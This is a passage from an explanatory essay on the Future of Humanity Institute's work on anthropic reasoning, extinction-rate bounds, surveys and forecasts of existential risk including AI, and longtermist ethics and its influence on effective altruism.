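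Taylor shows that the result doesn't depend on whether we assume self-sampling or self-indication. In her example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Under both assumptions, survivors should put the odds at 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. The assumptions give different answers only when the worlds that are still possible contain different numbers of people.

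Crisford did find one case in which the shadow holds. It requires that the universe has so many inhabited planets that some are sure to survive, that the rate of eruptions is the same on all of them, and that people treat themselves as a random pick only from those at the same stage of history. Survival is then no longer evidence about the rate, and only the last row of the table matters. That row favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But it is hard to say what "the same stage" means for alien species, and there is no obvious reason to choose such a narrow group. With a wider group, the original effect disappears and only the doomsday argument remains.

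Thomas also makes an assumption he acknowledges is controversial, that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Somebody who accepts the doomsday argument may deny this, but would then have to doubt the known odds of ordinary coin tosses too, whenever the result affects the size of the population. I expect most people would find that too implausible to accept.

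So the anthropic shadow fails as a general correction, although Sandberg, in his history of FHI, still calls it an important potential bias that will distort estimates unless corrected. Geologists still have to allow for ordinary gaps in the record, such as craters that have eroded away. Thomas strengthens the Tegmark–Bostrom limit by counting the whole 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, which raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. On this view, Hut and Rees were also justified in treating the Earth's survival as evidence.

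### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applied similar reasoning to all natural hazards at once, including undiscovered ones. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance that a species lasts *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000/87,000), or about 10%, if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, and roughly one in a million if it is 1 in 14,000.

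Older starting points give lower limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival has a 10% chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
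| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The probability that the risk is really so high depends both on these percentages and on how plausible a high risk was beforehand. But someone would need a very strong prior belief in a high risk to keep it against evidence of a million to one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still checked whether the anthropic shadow might distort their estimate. If a species needs a long time to develop language and science, anyone able to study the question will find a long past, even if extinction is common. They tested four models of how humans became capable of this. In the simplest, it happens by chance in a single step. Even if that step normally takes billions of years, the stricter limit rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The change is small because, if extinction were common, the few species that did produce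 scientists would have done so unusually early and would find a short past.

The limit fails only if scientists could almost never have appeared early. In the extreme model, humans take a fixed time to develop science, and if that time is close to 200,000 years, our survival seems to provide almost no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, because cultural change involves a lot of luck. For example, some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. On Thomas's analysis, even the extreme model doesn't undermine the limit, because it takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become scientists, when that survival is part of the evidence.

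They also checked the limit against data that don't depend on our own survival:

- **Other species.** Mammal species go extinct at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million species-years, well below the limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.
- **Mass extinctions.** The fossil record has 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.
- **Large impacts.** An asteroid at least five kilometres wide arrives about once in six million years.

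By one estimate, supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. That rate would break the 1 in 87,000 limit if every such eruption caused human extinction, but they clearly don't. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues called it an almost-realised existential catastrophe that conceivably left about a thousand people alive, but archaeologists later found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

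This is the strongest result of FHI's work on survivorship. It depends only on a rough date for the origin of our species and the assumption that natural risks haven't risen since, and it is consistent with independent data. Snyder-Beattie later used related methods to study how rare intelligent life is.

The limit doesn't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the stricter limit for all natural causes combined. A natural disease could also be more dangerous now that people carry it between continents by air. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that human inventions probably pose a greater risk of extinction than nature does, although they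 acknowledged that estimates of human-made risks are far more speculative.

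## How likely did FHI think a civilisation-ending catastrophe was?

FHI never adopted an official figure, but its two best-known estimates are similar. The median estimate at its 2008 conference was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, and in *The Precipice* (2020) Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Both are informed guesses, and nearly all of the risk in both comes from human inventions. Forecasters with good track records have since given much lower figures.

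### The 2008 survey

Guesses of this kind are older than FHI. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30% risk over five centuries in 1996, according to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put existential risk below 25%. At FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

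| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
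| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The row for AI is unusual because the last two figures are the same. The participants apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. By contrast, they considered natural diseases very likely to kill a million people but very unlikely to kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total after seeing the possible causes listed. They didn't report how many people answered. The choice of audience was probably a bigger problem, because people who think extinction is very unlikely have little reason to attend a conference about it.

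### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Physicists can calculate some risks instead of guessing, and their answers are often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such an answer at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

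P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, but if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. This makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

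A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
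- **Model.** In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- **Arithmetic.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues examined an influential analysis of the Brookhaven collider, which put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

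Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was about to start running. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of at most about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They saw no argument that justified a number that low, and said the latest safety report should not be the final word.

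They did praise that report's approach to black holes, because it used several arguments that would all have to fail for black holes to be a threat. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate. Any that didn't would be a new danger only if they also quickly lost their electric charge, which physicists think unlikely. And if both arguments failed, fast-growing black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

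One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, the one-in-a-billion probability in the example should still rise to about one in ten million.

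"Probing the Improbable" is weakest on the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. A physicist with other reasons to think the collider safe could put this chance at one in a billion too, and the total would then hardly change. The paper's main example of a real flaw also looks weaker now. It faulted Brookhaven's safety case for treating the Earth's survival as evidence, but Thomas's later analysis largely justifies doing so. The general point that an argument may be flawed still matters for very low estimates, but it makes almost no difference to high ones. With the same chance of error, an estimate of 10% might become 10.001%.

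### Ord's one in six

The largest risks in *The Precipice* are ones that nobody can calculate in this way. Ord gives his best guess for each, over the hundred years from 2020:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
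| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers and users didn't intend, accounts for more than half of the total. Nanotechnology, which had the same estimate as AI in 2008, no longer has its own row. The table covers permanent collapse and unshakeable tyranny as well as extinction, so the one in six is not directly comparable with the 19% from the conference.

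Ord had data for the natural risks, such as counts of asteroids and the dates of past eruptions. His total for them works out to one in a million per year, well below the upper limit that FHI derived from our species' long survival. His estimates for human-made risks are mostly judgement. For AI, he started from a common expert view that machines had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about one in five, which gives an overall risk of one in ten.

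Ord told readers that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that they were not precise or fully objective. He assumed that people would respond as the dangers became clearer. Had he assumed that humanity would carry on as usual, he would have put the total risk at about one in three.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest-emission scenarios had become less plausible and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He said some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI while others had lowered them, but he did not publish a new table of estimates.

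### What AI researchers said

FHI also helped start the practice of asking AI researchers about these risks. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of that.

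On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. That average depends heavily on who replied. About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The average was 24% among those who had attended conferences on general AI and 18% among those who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI. It was 6% among members of the Greek AI association, of whom only 10% responded, and 8% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom only 29% responded.

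The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to find out whether other sceptics had also declined to take part. Only three of the 28 then responded, which was too few to tell.

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey with Owain Evans and others at FHI, and published the results in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, a 25% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of an extremely good one.

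AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again, on a larger scale, in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 replies to the 2023 version, 15% of the people they contacted. They gave different wordings of the risk question to different people:

| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI has an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
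| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

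A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias a survey, and Grace and colleagues report that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. But that comparison can't show whether people declined because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was one of the roughly 20,000 people invited, and he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

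Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of the AI researchers surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to measure any change.

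### How the wording changes the answer

The last row of the table above is a reason for caution about these estimates. The fourth wording, in which people fail to control an advanced AI and it wipes them out, describes only some of the cases covered by the second, in which an advance in AI causes human extinction. Its probability can't be higher, yet the median was twice as high. The respondents were different people, but both groups were large and chosen at random. Presumably, naming a specific way to fail made failure easier to imagine.

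Forecasts of dates show the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the gap of nearly seventy years has no obvious explanation.

The format of an answer can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers up to almost a million times lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers.

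Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, before it began, using nearly the same question as the second wording. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. But the Harvard question added that AI development would be "unimpeded", and it was asked more than two years later.

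### Forecasters against specialists

Another approach is to ask people with a proven forecasting record, since knowing how AI works doesn't make somebody good at forecasting. "Superforecasters" are people the company Good Judgment has picked out for unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years.

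In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FHI had a small part in the background: the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2022 technical report by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock on improving judgements of existential risk. The tournament had 169 participants, who spent four months exchanging arguments, with prize money for persuading the other side. Their median forecasts for 2100 were:

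| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 6% and 1% estimates cover every cause, though the web page *Expert Opinion* presents them as estimates for AI alone. The specialists' figure for extinction is less than a third of the figure from FHI's conference, and the superforecasters' is about a twentieth of it.

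Neither side persuaded the other, which is discouraging because people who share their evidence and argue in good faith for months should usually move closer together. The superforecasters' record is a reason to give their view extra weight, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a year or so, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100. They have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

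A more worried group did better over a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at forecasters, three-quarters of whom thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is some evidence that they understand how fast AI is improving, but little evidence about whether AI will kill anybody.

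The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030, where rapid means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause after rapid progress was 15%.

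Splitting the question like this shows how much of the disagreement could come from different expectations about AI progress. Combining the 2% and the 10% into one figure requires knowing how likely each scenario is, and the panel's best-known answer on that is easy to misread. The experts predicted that 23% of the panel would later say that rapid progress by 2030 was the scenario that fitted best. An earlier report misstated this as a 23% probability of that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

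Experts and superforecasters largely agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups disagree about human extinction, for which there is no past case to learn from.

### What the numbers can support

None of these estimates is reliable enough to separate a 5% risk from a 15% one. Changing the wording can double the median, and asking a different group can multiply it by ten. Averaging more answers doesn't correct a bias that the respondents share. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the second of the 2023 wordings. Their median was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human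 experts. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

The estimates are more useful for ranking the dangers. Ord, the tournament's specialists and its superforecasters all rated AI as the largest risk of extinction or existential catastrophe, and the 2008 conference put it level with nanotechnology weapons. Ord and the conference both put engineered pandemics far above natural ones. These rankings are not independent, since many of the participants had read the same books, but they are similar even though the totals differ widely.

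How much the totals matter depends on the decision. Even the superforecasters' 1% would mean an expected loss of around 80 million lives among people alive today, which would justify far more spending on prevention than governments now provide, as long as some of that spending works. A government deciding whether to halt AI research, and so give up its possible benefits, would need a much more accurate estimate of the risk and of how far a halt would reduce it. Anyone who multiplies the risk by the value of all future generations would also need an accurate estimate, because one that is six times too high makes the result six times too high.

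## Why did FHI give the far future so much weight, and how did that shape effective altruism?

FHI's researchers gave the far future so much weight because it could contain vastly more people than are alive today. If those people matter morally, even a small cut in the risk of extinction could do more good than almost anything else. Bostrom published this argument two years before FHI opened, and it became one of the main sources of longtermism. The argument depends on disputed moral assumptions and on the factual assumption that humanity can become very safe and stay that way. Toby Ord did much to bring the argument into effective altruism, which at first concentrated on global poverty.

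### Astronomical waste

Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people that might be in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. Machinery built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second or fewer, so one star could run about 10^25 simulated minds.
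4. All the stars together could run about 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives.

For readers who doubt that software can be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that. Raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would be worth just as much. People can realistically change the pace of progress only by years or decades, so any noticeable effect on the risk matters more. Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, that reducing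 existential risk should be their priority "number one, two, three and four". According to the reference page *Astronomical waste*, many people now use his title for the loss from extinction, although he meant the loss from delay.

Others had counted future people before Bostrom. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might yet live, and a year later the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be many times worse than one killing 99% of people. Bostrom's estimates were much larger, and he added the comparison between speed and safety.

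### Which moral views support it?

The argument depends on a moral view that adds up well-being across people, so that a happy life counts just as much when there are trillions of others. The view must also treat creating happy people as good, which many philosophers deny.

The argument for giving the far future so much weight also requires not discounting it much. Economists often treat a benefit as worth slightly less for each year of delay. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but a steady rate of 1% a year would overturn it. At that rate, 10^38 lives beginning ten thousand years from now would count for less than one life today. In *The Precipice*, Ord accepts discounting a benefit for the chance that people won't be around to enjoy it, but not simply because they live later.

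Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction in 2003 would have meant about six billion people losing an average of 40 years each. He thought this loss was in the same range as world poverty or disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some people then alive would survive to enjoy a settled universe below about 1%. Anyone with this view who takes that chance seriously has a reason to want faster progress, because the people they care about are dying of old age. They have to balance safety against speed, whereas a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should always choose safety.

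Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so there is a case for preventing it even without longtermism. But the stronger claim that preventing it should come before nearly all other good causes depends on longtermism.

### Tiny probabilities and infinite stakes

Bostrom also wrote about two of the best-known problems with this kind of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, described and named the first, Pascal's mugging, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2007. Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the mugger can always offer more days. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion, an offer of a thousand quadrillion days has an expected value of 1,000 days, and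 he hands over the wallet if he maximises expected value.

Astronomical waste can lead to similar conclusions. A project with a 1 in 10^20 chance of securing a single century of 10^38 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, about a hundred million times the present population. Sandberg accepts that the problem bears on whether it is rational to investigate exotic risks.

Longtermists usually reply that the probabilities they care about are not tiny. Ord, for example, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. This is a good answer for a government that could change the risk noticeably. It is less convincing for a single donor, whose gift changes the risk by a minute amount, although a single vote is also very unlikely to change an election and many people still think voting is worthwhile.

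Another option is to ignore very small probabilities or to cap how good any outcome can be, but both have drawbacks. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked at FHI, showed in 2013 that every rule for choosing under uncertainty has at least one of three defects: it takes reckless gambles on tiny chances, turns down excellent gambles to avoid a slight extra risk, or ranks some options in a circle.

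The second problem is infinite ethics. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people, it may already hold infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. Saving a million lives would not increase an infinite total, so the aim of maximising the total would give no guidance. One could count only the consequences of one's own actions, but then any chance of producing infinite value would outweigh everything finite, including 10^38 lives. Bostrom set this problem aside in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* and later wrote a long paper about it. Nobody has found a solution that most philosophers accept.

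### Is prevention worth more when the risk is high?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if all of Bostrom's moral assumptions are right, people who think existential risk is high should usually put a lower value on reducing it.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk follows in four steps:

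1. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*. Adding up *v*(1 − *r*)^*i* over all future centuries gives an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20%, this is only four centuries' worth.
2. Surviving this century secures its own value and the expected value of what follows, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*.
3. Removing the fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*.
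4. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it was 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

Bostrom valued a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk at ten million years. In Thorstad's model, where *v* is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.01 × *v*/0.2, or 0.05*v*, which is five years. The figures differ so much because Bostrom meant a percentage point off the risk of *ever* failing, and surviving this century is only a small part of avoiding failure forever. At a constant risk, humanity would have a 1% chance of lasting a billion years only if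 the risk were about one in two million per century.

Thorstad also considers the case where each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of our century when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. Even with this growth, high risk is still the main obstacle to arguing that reducing it has enormous value.

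The best reply is that the danger is temporary. Sagan called our era a "time of perils", in which people can already destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to prevent it. This table gives the value, in present centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century for a while and then drops for good:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
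|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So prevention can be enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts we have good reason to expect both. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but gives little detail on how this would reduce the risk by that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the question as an FHI intern, built an economic model in which people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and Bostrom mainly fear new technology. He adds that countries tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

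He leaves out what may be the most important argument for FHI's position, that a well-designed superintelligence could keep later risks low. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, because many of the people most worried about AI also expect it to determine humanity's future permanently, for better or worse.

Longtermists can also appeal to uncertainty. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterward is one in a million per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives that scenario a 1% chance should still value the reduction at 160 centuries. The arithmetic is right, but the argument resembles Pascal's mugging more as the scenario becomes less likely. Longtermists therefore need a positive reason to expect lasting safety. Ord had worked on the same question, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential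 risk pessimism and the time of perils*, says his model extends one by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

### What if nobody knows which moral theory is right?

Few people are certain of the moral views behind longtermism, so FHI's researchers also studied how to act under moral uncertainty. Ord wrote the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the philosophers William MacAskill and Krister Bykvist. They defend a rule modelled on expected value, which scores each option by multiplying how strongly each moral theory favours it by one's confidence in that theory, then adding the results. A familiar weakness of the rule is that a theory on which the stakes are enormous can dominate the decision even if it is very unlikely to be true. It is also unclear how to compare how strongly different theories favour an option.

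In 2006 Bostrom suggested an alternative, the moral parliament. Each moral theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's confidence in the theory, who bargain and vote. Bostrom described it as "a kind of metaphor" in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord worked it out more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

Their example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least:

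| Theory | Kira's confidence | What she may eat |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs counts, but not of clams | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If she follows her most likely theory, she will eat the pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she will eat the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither method accounts for how serious a mistake would be. In a parliament of 100, sixty delegates strongly object to the pie and ten to the linguine, but nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry.

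The voting rule encourages this compromise. Delegates believe that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so they have reason to bargain even with a small group. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so Kira never acts on an unpopular option by chance.

In the moral parliament, a theory doesn't get extra delegates because more would be at stake if it were true. Someone who is 20% confident in total utilitarianism would probably give some of their money to protecting the far future, but needn't give all of it. However, the parliament's choices can be inconsistent. With three equally likely theories, a majority of delegates may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Settling all of life's decisions in one session would avoid this, but is impossible in practice. Newberry and Ord also concede that choosing the right rules for the parliament may be about as hard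 as working out the ideal form of government.

### How the far future entered effective altruism

FHI's earliest link to effective altruism was *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that began in 2006. Its main writers were Robin Hanson, an American economist and unsalaried FHI research associate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked for the organisation now called MIRI. FHI helped start and support the blog, but these two wrote much of what made it influential. Yudkowsky's posts on clear thinking became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009, while Hanson kept the original blog. Many LessWrong readers later became effective altruists.

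Ord's interest in charity had a different origin. As a graduate student in 2005, he wrote an essay on whether people should give up luxuries to save lives, a question the philosopher Peter Singer had made famous. He then decided to give away much of his lifetime income. In 2009 he met MacAskill, and they launched Giving What We Can that November with 23 members. In its early years it mainly recommended charities that fight poverty and disease. According to Giving What We Can, 64 people had joined within a year and pledged $21 million. The charity thanks FHI for early support, though FHI probably helped most by employing Ord.

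According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the organization began in 2011 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the name "effective altruism" was chosen in the process. People outside Oxford had similar ideas. GiveWell, for example, had been comparing charities in the United States since 2007.

Ord had mentioned existential risk to MacAskill at their first meeting, and MacAskill later recalled thinking Ord was insane. The subject gradually became more prominent. From 2014 to 2016, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should set priorities and handle risks from new technology. Bostrom presented the case for the far future in *Astronomical stakes*, a talk published by EA Global (2015), the movement's main conference series. MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism"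 in about 2017. FHI later shared Trajan House with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough traces longtermism to Bostrom, Parfit and the philosopher John Broome.

Some critics deny that effective altruism really changed direction. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, argues that the movement's core had always cared about existential risk but talked about poverty to the public and newcomers. She is right that this concern was there from the start. But Ord gave his own money to fight poverty, and global health has continued to receive a large share of the movement's donations, which would be strange if poverty had only been a way to recruit people. It is more likely that people who already knew the argument for reducing existential risk gradually gave it more weight. FHI supplied much of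 the theory, but MacAskill's organising, Yudkowsky's writing and Open Philanthropy's money probably did at least as much to spread it.

### Democracy, method and money

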